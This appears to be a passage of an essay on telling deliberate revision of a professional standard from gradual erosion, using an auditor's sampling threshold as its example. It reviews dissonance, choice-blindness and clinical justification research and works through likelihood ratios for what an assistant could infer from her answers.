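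In most laboratories, two groups of students wrote for up to five minutes in favour of higher tuition fees, supposedly to inform a university committee. The experimenter reminded one group that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. The students rated their agreement with raising fees from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), usually both before the session and after writing. The main analysis included 3,822 students after exclusions.

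| Average | For higher fees, free to refuse | For higher fees, told to write | Other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude before (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Attitude after (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who wrote in favour of higher fees were slightly more favourable to them afterwards than students who wrote about something else (d = 0.26). Reminding students that they could refuse made them feel freer but made no difference to their attitudes (d = −0.03). This result contradicts the view that people come to approve of an act because they chose it freely.

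Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students in the second group still felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, yet the researchers had still taken the results to support the theory. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling. Among students who wrote in favour of higher fees, only those who reported high freedom shifted their attitudes towards the essay. But the team found this correlation after the fact, and, as Sleegers and colleagues note, students with firm views may have felt less free and also been harder to move.

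The earlier studies are too small to settle the dispute. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 studies of this kind and found that the groups averaged about 17 people, excluding those in their own work. A study would need 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology, and no earlier study had that many.

It is also unclear why writing the essay changed attitudes. Students who wrote in favour of higher fees reported more discomfort than the others, as Festinger would expect and Bem would not. But among those who were free to refuse, the students who felt more conflicted ended up less favourable to higher fees. Perhaps discomfort didn't drive the change, or perhaps students who had already changed their minds no longer remembered feeling torn, since they reported their feelings last. They may also have persuaded themselves by thinking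 of arguments. The auditor writes no essay when she skips an invoice, so if thinking of arguments caused the change, skipping invoices might not affect her opinion until someone asked her to defend skipping them.

### Ratings that spread apart by themselves

Dissonance theory also applies to ordinary choices, because choosing one good option means giving up the merits of the other. In 1956, Brehm asked women to rate household products, let them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the products again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Researchers have replicated this *free-choice* result many times (Sharot, 2010) and have commonly interpreted it as dissonance reduction (Lee and Holyoak, 2023).

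Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that ratings of chosen and rejected items could spread apart even if nobody's attitude changed. Suppose a person's true liking for a mug or a lamp is equally likely to be 4 or 6, and each rating is randomly one point too high or too low. If 400 people rate both items at 5, they then choose the one they truly prefer, or toss a coin if they like both equally. When they rate the items again, the errors average out, so the chosen items average about 5.5 and the rejected ones about 4.5.

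| True liking | People | Chosen item, second rating | Rejected item, second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item at 6, the other at 4 | 200 | 6 | 4 |
| Both at 6 | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| Both at 4 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 400 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Both items started at 5, so a one-point gap has opened without any change in what people like. Their choices reveal preferences that the first ratings had missed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that Chen and Risen's general proof is incorrect as stated, although the result holds in a particular case. The example still shows that spreading alone doesn't prove a change of attitude.

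An assistant could make the same mistake about the auditor. If she names 5,000 in January and approves of 20,000 in June, her lapses may have changed her mind. But perhaps she never cared much about small invoices and gave the textbook figure in January, in which case her lapses revealed an opinion she already held.

Researchers have since found ways around the problem. One is to compare people who follow the usual procedure with a group that rates everything twice before choosing. Any spread in that group's ratings can't be an effect of the choice, so researchers can subtract it. Another is to make sure preferences can't guide the choice. Sharot had people choose between holiday destinations they believed were flashing past too quickly to read, but the screen showed no destinations. People later gave higher ratings to the places they thought they had chosen, but not to places that a computer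 had chosen for them.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoid the artefact, with 2,191 participants. They found a moderate effect (d = 0.40) and no sign that unpublished failures could explain it. However, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences*, ran a large preregistered experiment on risky decisions with real money at stake and found no effect of choice alone. So choosing probably changes what people like in some settings, though less than the early studies suggested. Some brain-imaging research suggests that the change happens while people are deciding, which would make it closer to judgement shift than to dissonance reduction.

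### Believing an answer one never gave

Choice blindness experiments, in which researchers secretly switch a person's choice, also avoid the artefact, because the person ends up defending something they rejected. In Johansson (2013), people chose again between the same pairs of faces after a switch. They more often picked the face they had first rejected, and they also rated it as more attractive when they saw it alone.

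In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested opinions on Swedish schools and the environment. Participants marked how far they agreed with 12 statements on a 100-millimetre line. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter, but the tablet had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the line. Half of the participants only read out each answer, while the others also explained it. Everyone could correct their answers, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. A few minutes later, and again after about a week, they rated the same statements on paper.

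The study consisted of two experiments with 140 and 232 participants. The table gives the average shift towards the false answer, calculated from the team's combined estimates.

| Shift towards the false answer (mm) | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it, only read it out | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected it, only read it out | 3.0 | 1.5 |
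| Corrected it and gave reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Among people who accepted a false answer, the opinions of those who gave reasons for it shifted about 10 millimetres further. The shift faded by about the same amount in both groups, so giving reasons seems to have made it larger without making it fade more slowly. After a week, 41% to 47% of the accepted false answers were on the opposite side from the original opinion, compared with 12% to 17% of unaltered answers.

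But the effect of giving reasons is less certain than the table suggests. It was not significant in either experiment across all the altered answers, including those that people corrected (p = 0.23 and 0.085). People who had to give reasons also corrected slightly more answers, though not significantly (53% against 44% in the first experiment and 56% against 46% in the second). If the extra corrections came from people with firm opinions, those who still accepted a false answer would have been easier to influence from the start, which could account for part of the 10 millimetres. Talking for longer about an accepted answer didn't increase the shift, which also counts against the idea that each further argument adds to it.

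### When the question produces the approval

The auditor's log is accurate, unlike the altered answers, but an assistant can still use it to suggest something false. If the assistant tells her that she decided to change her threshold in March, when it actually drifted gradually, and she believes it, she is in much the same position as the participants who defended an answer they never gave.

Suppose she has no opinion about 20,000 when the assistant asks whether she endorses it and why. She says yes and explains that invoices in that range rarely contain errors that matter. A week later she believes what she said. The assistant now drafts every plan at 20,000, and she signs them. When it asks again in the summer, she says yes with more conviction. The first question may have helped to produce this second answer, so the second answer may be weaker confirmation of the first than it seems. This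 sequence is an extrapolation from the experiments, none of which involved an expert with an assistant. If it does happen, the assistant has led her to ratify a change that came about by erosion, while trying to find out which changes were deliberate.

Asking can also help the expert catch a mistake. Participants in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments rejected half of the false answers, and an auditor may likewise look at the log and say she never meant to stop at 20,000.

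Discomfort can even push her back towards the old standard. In a 1994 experiment by Jeff Stone, Aronson and others, students who urged other people to use condoms and then recalled times they hadn't used them were more likely to buy condoms than students who did only one of these things. An auditor who explains why small invoices matter and then sees her log might go back to 5,000 for the same reason. Going back wouldn't show that the change was erosion, because guilt can also make an expert disown a deliberate revision. So the order in which the assistant raises these things could affect whether she endorses the change.

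### A standard held for years

Most of these experiments used attitudes that people had just formed or held lightly, about faces, household products or holidays, whereas the auditor may have defended her 5,000 threshold for twenty years.

The replication by Vaidis and colleagues is closer to her case, because the students began firmly against higher fees. Writing in favour of the fees moved them about half a point further than writing about something else, but they were still clearly opposed, at 2.6 out of 9. A single lapse would therefore probably make an auditor who holds a firm standard only a little less sure of it.

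People were also more likely to correct a false answer when they were confident in their original opinion. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, average confidence was 77 out of 100 for the false answers that people corrected and 58 for those they accepted. An auditor who is sure of her standard is therefore more likely to object if the assistant misdescribes it. However, the first experiment showed no sign that confidence reduced the later change in attitude.

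Evidence from outside the laboratory would help, but Festinger's most famous case is in doubt. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), he and two colleagues described a group that supposedly became more committed to its beliefs after a predicted flood didn't come. In 2025, Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the leader recanted and the group broke up. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint responding to the replication, discusses archival work on the book and studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people have much more at stake than when writing a five-minute essay.

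The largest gap is that the students wrote only one essay, while the auditor has skipped invoices on dozens of evenings. Each lapse might weaken her standard a little more until she has changed her mind completely. Or the effect might level off, because she keeps hearing the old threshold from colleagues and seeing it in the firm's manual. The experiments can't show which would happen. They apply more directly to an auditor who used 5,000 only out of habit, since she had no firm opinion to protect when the assistant first asked.

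## What professionals say when asked to justify a departure from standard

Most people in the experiments on rationalization and dissonance had little at stake and no training in what they were judging. Professionals often have to give reasons for departing from a standard as part of their work, and other people sometimes check those reasons.

The most encouraging results come from medicine, where software can detect when a doctor departs from a guideline, much as the assistant detects the auditor's threshold. In 2008, Stephen Persell and colleagues built such a system at a medical centre in Chicago. If a patient wasn't receiving a recommended treatment, such as a beta blocker for heart failure, a yellow light appeared in their electronic record. The doctor could order the treatment or enter a medical reason for withholding it, which turned off the reminder for a year.

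Doctors recorded 650 medical exceptions to quality measures in seven months, 36 of them without a medical reason. A panel of their peers judged 93.6% of the other 614 medically appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain, according to Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010).

Preventive services such as screening tests account for much of this success. Cardiovascular Business' *AIM* lists 334 appropriate exceptions and 2 inappropriate ones for them. Excluding these services, the panel approved about 87% of exceptions. In another 78 of the 650 cases, the doctor only pointed out that the patient didn't have the diagnosis that had triggered the reminder.

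Some of the rejected reasons were honest mistakes. In AHRQ's *National Web-Based Teleconference on Health IT* (2011), David Baker, a member of the team, describes a doctor who had incorrectly recorded that patients with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, shouldn't take aspirin.

### Valid reasons and operative reasons

The panel judged whether each reason was *valid*, meaning that it would justify withholding the treatment, and not whether it was *operative*, meaning that it led the doctor to withhold it. A doctor who kept patients off aspirin because she feared it would harm their eyes had an operative reason that wasn't valid. Another doctor might forget to prescribe a beta blocker, see the yellow light, find a slow heartbeat in the patient's notes and enter that as the reason. The panel would approve it, although the heartbeat had nothing to do with the omission.

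Baker describes a doctor who can't believe she forgot something so important, opens the medication history, and sees that she had stopped the drug because of a side effect. In his example, the notes remind her of the reason she acted on. But a doctor who really had forgotten the drug could search the same notes and find a valid reason that was new to her.

Similarly, a reviewer could confirm that invoices below 20,000 euros rarely contain significant errors but still not know whether the auditor stopped tracing them for that reason.

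Persell's team warned that doctors might behave differently if money depended on their answers. *Implementation of EHR-Based Strategies to Improve Outpatient CAD Care* (2012) describes four practices that added feedback reports and financial incentives to their reminders about heart disease. On three of the four measures, doctors recorded more exceptions but did not prescribe more of the recommended drugs. Peer reviewers still found most of the exceptions appropriate, but a review of whether the reasons were valid can't show whether doctors had begun recording reasons they already had or had begun looking for reasons to record.

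British family doctors can also exclude patients from the targets that affect their pay. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* quotes a study that found generally low rates of exclusion and "little evidence of widespread gaming". So a financial motive doesn't always lead professionals to make a lot of excuses.

### Checking what doctors did next

A reason is easier to check when it commits the person to doing something. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied alerts about pairs of drugs that were likely to cause serious injury if taken together. Prescribers at practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals could cancel the order or override the alert, but to override it they had to choose a reason from a short list, such as "Will monitor as recommended". They overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts in three years.

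The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 338 of these 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate, based mainly on how dangerous the drug combination was. A pharmacist then read the patients' charts to see whether the prescriber had done what the chosen reason implied. Karen Nanji, a physician on the team, independently checked 80 of the charts and mostly agreed with the pharmacist.

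| Reason chosen | Overrides checked | What the charts showed |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | Prescriber ordered the test in time: 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | Prescriber adjusted or monitored the dose: 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Enough time had passed to tell: 63 (80.8%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | Notes contained a possible reason: 70 (87.5%) |

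The chart supported the prescriber's response in 63.3% of the 338 appropriate overrides. Support was least common when prescribers had said they would monitor the patient. Some may have meant to order the test and forgotten, while others may have picked the option that cleared the alert fastest. In either case, the patient did not get the monitoring that was supposed to make the drug combination safe.

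The prescribers who chose "Other" and explained nothing did best. In 47 of those 80 cases, the patient had been on both drugs before. The prescriber may have known this and not typed it. But the reviewers would have counted any good reason they found, even one the prescriber had never considered.

Staff physicians, the more experienced prescribers, were no more reliable than the rest. Judging by the figures, they followed through on just under half of their appropriate overrides, compared with about three quarters for everyone else. The analysis didn't adjust for other differences between the groups, and everyone in the sample overrode alerts unusually often.

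How often a stated reason is valid also depends on the quality of the rule. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined medication alerts that intensive care staff overrode, giving "Inaccurate warning" as their reason. Two reviewers judged 61 of 93 such overrides (66%) to be appropriate, including 40 of 48 for drug allergies and 21 of 30 for doses, but none of 15 for drug interactions. Allergy lists often include drugs that a patient has since taken safely, so a doctor who dismisses an allergy warning is usually right. In a larger study of allergy warnings, summarised by AHRQ PSNet (2019), reviewers approved of more than 96% of overrides.

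If the old threshold of 5,000 was far too strict, almost any reason the auditor gave for abandoning it could pass a review. A high pass rate would then be better evidence about the threshold than about how well she knows her own reasons.

The list of reasons can also distort the answer. Intensive care staff who chose a listed reason couldn't add a comment. The paper suggests that some may have called the interaction warnings inaccurate because they were already watching their patients closely, which would be a reason to accept the risk but wouldn't make the warning inaccurate. The paper also cites evidence that tailoring the options raised the rate of appropriate responses by about 12%.

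### Defending a change in public

Researchers who run clinical trials register in advance which outcomes they will measure, so they can't pick the most flattering results afterwards. They may change an outcome after the trial has begun, but the CONSORT guidelines, which many journals endorse, require them to report and explain the change in their paper.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked trials in five leading medical journals and wrote to the journals about 58 that had misreported their outcomes. The journals published 23 of the letters, and 20 teams of researchers replied. Nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements.

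Readers could check many of these claims against the paper or the public register. One team said that word limits had kept it from fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, but its paper reported 16 unregistered outcomes. Another said it had made clear that physician-diagnosed pneumonia was not a primary outcome, but its paper called this the "co-primary outcome".

Eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, but six of them added caveats or made further problematic claims. Goldacre and colleagues report this as eight out of all 58 trials. Most teams never had a published letter to answer, so eight out of 20 is probably a fairer rate, though still a poor one. Only one of the 58 papers received a correction.

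Goldacre and colleagues don't claim to know why the replies were so bad. The researchers may not have understood the rules, or they may have understood them and been defending their reputations. They may also have had what the team calls "motivated misunderstandings", meaning that they didn't understand the rules well and preferred not to learn. These three possibilities resemble the auditor who is mistaken, the one who lies and the one who deceives herself.

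The results are harsher than those for doctors partly because of how the team selected its cases. It sent letters only about trials it had already found to be misreported, so anyone who defended the reporting was likely to be wrong. The people who wrote the letters also judged the replies.

A bad defence doesn't prove that the change was made for a bad reason. One team explained that it had reported length of stay separately for survivors because a difference in deaths between the groups could have biased the result. That may well be a valid reason, and it may have been the real one. The team's failure was not declaring the change in its paper. An auditor could likewise raise her threshold after a careful review, forget to document the change, and then defend it badly when a partner finds out.

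### Why therapists leave out parts of a treatment

Psychotherapists often work from manuals that set out a tested treatment, and many depart from them. Researchers call this *therapist drift*. *Challenging rigidity in Anorexia (treatment, training and supervision)* defines the term to include therapists who actively decide to ignore key parts of a manual and those who passively avoid them. The term therefore covers both deliberate revision and erosion.

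Therapists commonly drift from standard treatment. *Therapist Drift from CBT is Associated with Substance Use Among IPV Offenders* studied treatment for people who had been violent to their partners and found that 40.3% of sessions met the criteria for high drift from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Therapists don't always report drift accurately. *A Comparison Between Clinical Guidelines and Real-World Treatment Data* cites evidence that real sessions contain few of the recommended techniques even when clinicians say they offered them.

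Therapists who leave out part of a treatment often explain the omission as kindness. *Ten misconceptions about trauma-focused CBT for PTSD*, written for therapists by people who train and supervise them, traces many mistaken beliefs about the treatment to a compassionate wish to spare patients further distress. It traces others to a lack of confidence or to supervisors who passed the beliefs on.

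In *Confronting trauma as a team*, therapists said they had feared that patients wouldn't cope with trauma-focused treatment. Their fear changed after they learned a trauma therapy and delivered it alongside colleagues. The paper also cites a Norwegian study in which only a few patients reported worse symptoms. So the fear was mostly mistaken, but it was apparently sincere and may have been the therapists' real reason for avoiding the treatment.

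Researchers have also linked drift to factors a therapist would be unlikely to give as a reason. *Clinicians' Experiences of Delivering Cognitive Behaviour Therapy Ten (CBT‐T)* lists therapists' own anxiety, along with their knowledge, experience, age and theoretical orientation. A therapist who says that a patient isn't ready to talk about an assault may be right, but she may also be avoiding a session that would upset her. If both are true, even she may not know which one led to her decision.

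The psychologists Glenn Waller and Hannah Turner wrote an often-cited 2016 review on the subject. According to *A guide for self-help guides*, they recommend using CBT techniques on the negative beliefs that lead therapists to drift. One technique is to test a belief by acting against it, for example by starting the trauma work and seeing whether the patient copes. This would show whether the therapist's reason for avoiding the work is valid, and if she still avoided it after a good result, she might learn something about her motives.

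This research has no percentage comparable to those for doctors, because it mostly relates drift to therapists' traits and beliefs instead of having a panel judge each explanation. It also doesn't rule out that drift can improve the treatment. *Challenging rigidity in Anorexia* raises the possibility that applying a manual too strictly causes some treatments to fail.

### A sincere belief that was false

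A programmer who starts using AI tools for most of her work might say that they make her faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025) tested this belief in a randomised trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

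Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The researchers calculated this from the times that developers had reported for each task, so the developers themselves supplied the evidence against their belief. They would have struggled to see it, since nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Experts in economics and machine learning also predicted that AI would cut the time taken, by 39% and 38% respectively. As Nisbett and Wilson would suggest, the developers may have been relying on the same plausible theory instead of their memory of the work.

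Developers in the trial weren't asked why they used AI. But if a developer adopted it to save time, and would have stopped on learning that it slowed her down, then speed was her real reason, and her change was deliberate but based on a false belief. Someone who enjoyed the tools and would have kept using them regardless might also say she used them to save time.

The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025, and the estimates have since changed. METR ran a second experiment later that year with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, reports that developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a slowdown.

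METR (2026) says AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. Between 30% and 50% of developers also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those may be the tasks where AI helps most.

The developers' estimates may still be too high. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) cites an overall speedup of 6%, while the developers' own estimates were much higher. This gap is much less certain than the one in the first trial because some developers and tasks were missing from the sample.

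### When having to give a reason changes the practice

Asking professionals to justify themselves can also change what they do. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested three ways to reduce antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. One required doctors to write a justification, another suggested alternative treatments on the screen, and the third sent doctors a ranking comparing their prescribing with their peers'. The researchers gave all the practices some education about the guidelines, then randomly assigned each practice to receive one or more of the measures or none (the control group).

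*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes the justification prompt used in an earlier pilot trial. The prompt summarised the guideline and asked the doctor to give a reason for the prescription, which other clinicians could see in the patient's record. If the doctor wrote nothing, the record would state that no justification was given. A doctor who cancelled the prescription didn't have to write anything.

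The rates below come from Balbi's *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*, except the control group's, which come from 2 Minute Medicine's *Behavioral interventions reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescription*. The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important* reports the two significant effects. The groups overlap because practices could receive more than one intervention.

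| | Inappropriate prescribing before | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23% | 5% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with peers | 20% | 4% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22% | 6% | Not significant |

*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* gives a confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.1 points for written justification. Medical Xpress' *Effectiveness of behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016) stresses that the two successful measures were social, unlike suggesting alternatives. The contrast is less clear than it sounds, because prescribing fell by about 16 points both with suggested alternatives and with peer comparison.

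Prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control group, so much of the improvement was not due to justifications. In the smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the overall rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the researchers couldn't attribute the drop to any of the three measures.

The larger trial is still good evidence that having to give a reason affects conduct. Some doctors probably cancelled a prescription because they had no reason they wanted colleagues to read, and others because cancelling was quicker than typing. An auditor who had to explain each skipped invoice in a file that her partner reads might likewise lower her threshold back to 5,000. That wouldn't reveal how it had risen, and the assistant would have explanations only for the invoices she still chose to skip, which are likely to be the easiest to defend.

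### Where the reasons held up

The results range from Persell's panel approving 94% of exceptions to COMPare finding errors in nearly all the replies, but the studies measured different things. Persell's panel judged whether a reason was medically sound, Slight and colleagues checked whether the prescriber had followed through, and Goldacre and colleagues checked whether the researchers had described the rules and their own papers correctly.

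Prescribers who chose a reason from a fixed list often failed to do what they had said, but the trial researchers, who could write what they liked, did worse. The use of a list therefore doesn't explain the differences by itself. People can easily pick a reason from a list without thinking, but free text gives them room to argue.

Whether anyone would follow up may matter more. In Persell's system, reviewers looked at the exceptions, and doctors discussed the bad ones at a faculty meeting. Goldacre and colleagues point out that the trial researchers could expect only one round of criticism. The researchers were also defending published work against a public accusation, while the doctors were making a routine note about a patient. The studies can't show which of these conditions made the difference, because they all varied together, along with how sound the departures were to begin with.

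High pass rates also don't show that professionals know why they act, since most of the checks tested only whether a reason was valid. One of Persell's results comes closer to testing whether doctors acted on the reason they gave. After the panel told doctors that 19 of their exceptions were inappropriate, the doctors changed the patient's treatment in eight cases. In those eight, the doctor may well have been acting on her stated reason, because she abandoned the departure after the panel rejected that reason, but she may also have been deferring to the panel. In the other 11, the doctor may have disagreed with the panel, the patient's situation may have changed, or the doctor may have had another reason all along that wasn't on the form.

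## When a stated reason is evidence of deliberate revision

An auditor might say she stopped tracing small invoices because they rarely contain errors that matter. She could be right about the invoices and still have stopped for another reason. People can describe an invented reason as fluently as a real one, so an assistant learns little from how well she explains hers. It learns more by considering how likely she would have been to give the same explanation if the change had come about another way.

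Statisticians express this comparison as a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. *Likelihood ratio*, by So8res, uses the example of a murder with a knife. If Professor Plum were the killer, there would be a 25% chance he had used a knife, and if Mrs White were the killer, a 5% chance. The ratio is 5, so the knife counts in favour of Plum being the killer. A ratio of 1 would mean the knife made no difference.

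For the endorsement question, the ratio is

P(yes | deliberate) / P(yes | not deliberate)

Multiplying the odds before the answer by this ratio gives the odds after it. If almost every auditor would say yes however the change came about, the ratio is close to 1 and her yes provides very little evidence, even if she means it.

### The auditor in numbers

Nobody has measured these probabilities for auditors. The figures here are stipulated, to show how the calculation works.

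Suppose that before the assistant asks an auditor whether she endorses the change, deliberate revision and erosion are equally likely, and that erosion is equally likely to be akrasia, judgement shift or unnoticed drift. An auditor who revised her threshold deliberately says yes with probability 0.95. The remaining 0.05 covers people who now regret the change or feel guilty about it. An auditor whose judgement shifted under a deadline is just as likely to say yes, because she now thinks 20,000 euros is right. One whose threshold drifted looks at the log, finds the figure reasonable and says yes with probability 0.90. An akratic auditor would say no if she were candid, but I give her a 0.55 probability of saying yes because the assistant might ask at nine in the evening or she might be too embarrassed to admit the lapse.

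Averaging over the three forms of erosion gives

(0.55 + 0.95 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.80

The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, for a yes and 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25, for a no. If the odds start even, a yes raises the probability of deliberate revision to 54%, and a no lowers it to 20%.

| History | Before the answer | Probability of a yes | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
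| Deliberate revision | 50% | 0.95 | 54% | 20% |
| Akrasia | 17% | 0.55 | 10% | 60% |
| Judgement shift | 17% | 0.95 | 18% | 7% |
| Unnoticed drift | 17% | 0.90 | 17% | 13% |

A "no" is much more informative than a "yes", mainly because it points to akrasia. But one in five "no" answers would come from an auditor who revised her threshold deliberately.

Most of the misleading answers come from auditors who sincerely approve of a change they never made for a reason, so a yes would remain weak evidence even if auditors were more honest about cutting corners. Suppose we change one input and assume that every akratic auditor tells the truth, which lowers her probability of saying yes from 0.55 to 0. The average for erosion drops to 0.62, and a yes now raises the probability of deliberate revision to 61% instead of 54%, which is still far from proof.

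Evidence from before the change can shift the probability far more. Suppose the assistant looks for a dated note, written before the threshold moved, in which the auditor gives the error data as her reason for moving it. Suppose also that the probability of finding such a note is 0.40 if the change was deliberate and 0.05 if it was not. If the assistant finds one, the likelihood ratio is 8, which turns odds of 1.19 to 1 into 9.5 to 1 and raises the probability from 54% to about 90%. If it searches and finds none, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, and the probability falls from 54% to about 43%.

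Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the answer and the note are independent once we know whether the change was deliberate. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because an auditor whose judgement has shifted is probably more likely to write herself a note than one who never noticed anything. Suppose the probability of a note is 0.12 after judgement shift, 0.02 after drift and 0.01 after akrasia, which still averages 0.05. A yes makes judgement shift a more likely form of erosion, so the note becomes slightly weaker evidence of deliberate revision, and the result falls from 90% to 89%.

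The independence assumption can also fail badly. Someone who said yes in June will usually say yes in July, regardless of how her threshold changed. If the assistant asked the endorsement question five times and treated each yes as independent, it would reach a probability of 70% even though it learned nothing after the first answer.

### What the ratio leaves out

Some statisticians and philosophers, known as likelihoodists, think inference should stop at such ratios. In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a critic objects that the data can make one hypothesis less likely than another without being evidence for or against either. The critic quotes Richard Royall, a prominent likelihoodist, as accepting that observations provide no evidence about a single hypothesis on its own.

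The objection has less force here because the change either was deliberate or was not, so evidence that favors one possibility over the other must change the probability of both. But a change that was not deliberate can have several histories, and the probability of a yes after such a change depends on how common each history is. In a firm where all erosion was akrasia, the likelihood ratio for a yes would be 0.95 / 0.55, and the same answer would raise the probability that the change was deliberate to 63%.

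According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, likelihoodists also want to rely only on objective likelihoods, though people sometimes disagree about the values. The auditor's partner and her assistant could easily disagree about how often a tired auditor admits she was tired, and they have no data to settle it. Even if they agreed on a likelihood ratio, it would be hard to compare with ratios from other settings. In *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, Vieland (2016) agrees with the philosopher Ian Hacking that the same ratio can mean different strengths of evidence in different applications, though she thinks careful calibration could solve the problem.

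So an assistant shouldn't take the 54% or the 90% literally. The calculation is still useful for deciding what to look for, which is evidence that auditors often leave when they revise deliberately and rarely leave otherwise.

### Whether she knew, and what she knew then

An expert can't adopt a change she hasn't noticed, so if the auditor revised her threshold deliberately, she should normally have known about it before the assistant brought it up. She might have shown this by telling a junior in May to start at 20,000, or by giving that figure when planning a job with a colleague who had never seen the log.

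Such evidence rules out unnoticed drift. With the stipulated figures, and assuming that deliberate revisers always know what they have done, it raises the probability that the change was deliberate, given a yes, from 54% to 66%. The probability rises no further because the akratic auditor also knew, every evening, that she was stopping early, and the auditor whose judgement shifted could have told anyone who asked that she no longer bothered with small invoices.

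If she didn't know that her threshold had changed, that doesn't prove much either, because she may have changed it carefully and then forgotten. Suppose she reviewed the error data, changed the template for her sampling plans and never thought about it again. A year later she might say that her threshold is 5,000, because that is the figure she learned in training, and be surprised by the log.

The reason must also have been available when her practice changed. Error data that she first opened in September can't explain why a threshold rose in March, and the assistant may be able to check when she opened the file. But a valid reason can be in the files without anyone having acted on it, so passing this check is weak evidence. A record from the time is better evidence because it shows that she had the reason in mind and doesn't depend on her later memory.

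Even a dated record that precedes the change and gives a relevant reason can mislead. At nine in the evening, with the pile of invoices in front of her, the auditor might write, "Small invoices aren't worth the time. Start at 20,000 from now on." If she thought this because of the deadline, then the deadline also explains the note, and the change is still erosion.

Notes would also be weaker evidence if auditors learned that the assistant looked for them. Suppose the probability of a note after erosion rose from 0.05 to 0.20. Finding a note would then raise the probability of deliberate revision only from 54% to 70%. A note would be stronger evidence if the auditor included the error rates she had found, or the result that would make her go back to 5,000. Someone looking for permission to go home could write that too, but it would take her longer, and her colleagues could hold her to it.

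### Whether she would go back

An auditor who changed her practice deliberately would have dropped the change if her reason for it had failed. The assistant can't rerun March with different error data, but may later see what the auditor does when her reason fails. Suppose she takes on a client with weak purchasing controls, and several invoices of about 9,000 euros turn out to be false. If she starts tracing from 5,000 for that client, her views about error are evidently guiding her work. If she stays at 20,000 and explains that the client is small anyway, the error data probably had little to do with the change.

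The doctors who changed a patient's treatment after a panel rejected their reasons gave evidence of deliberate revision, though they may only have been deferring to the panel. Similarly, the auditor might go back to 5,000 because the false invoices embarrassed her.

A more serious problem is that the test concerns what keeps the practice going now, which may differ from what started it. Suppose the auditor's threshold drifted up unnoticed, and she thought of the argument about errors only when the assistant asked. She now believes the argument and would go back to 5,000 if it turned out to be wrong. She passes the test, although the argument played no part in the fourteen months of drift.

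The test can also give the wrong result for someone who did revise deliberately. After a year of stopping at 20,000, she may continue out of habit even when new data should make her return to her earlier practice. An assistant that saw only her failure to change back would probably conclude, wrongly, that her original decision wasn't deliberate.
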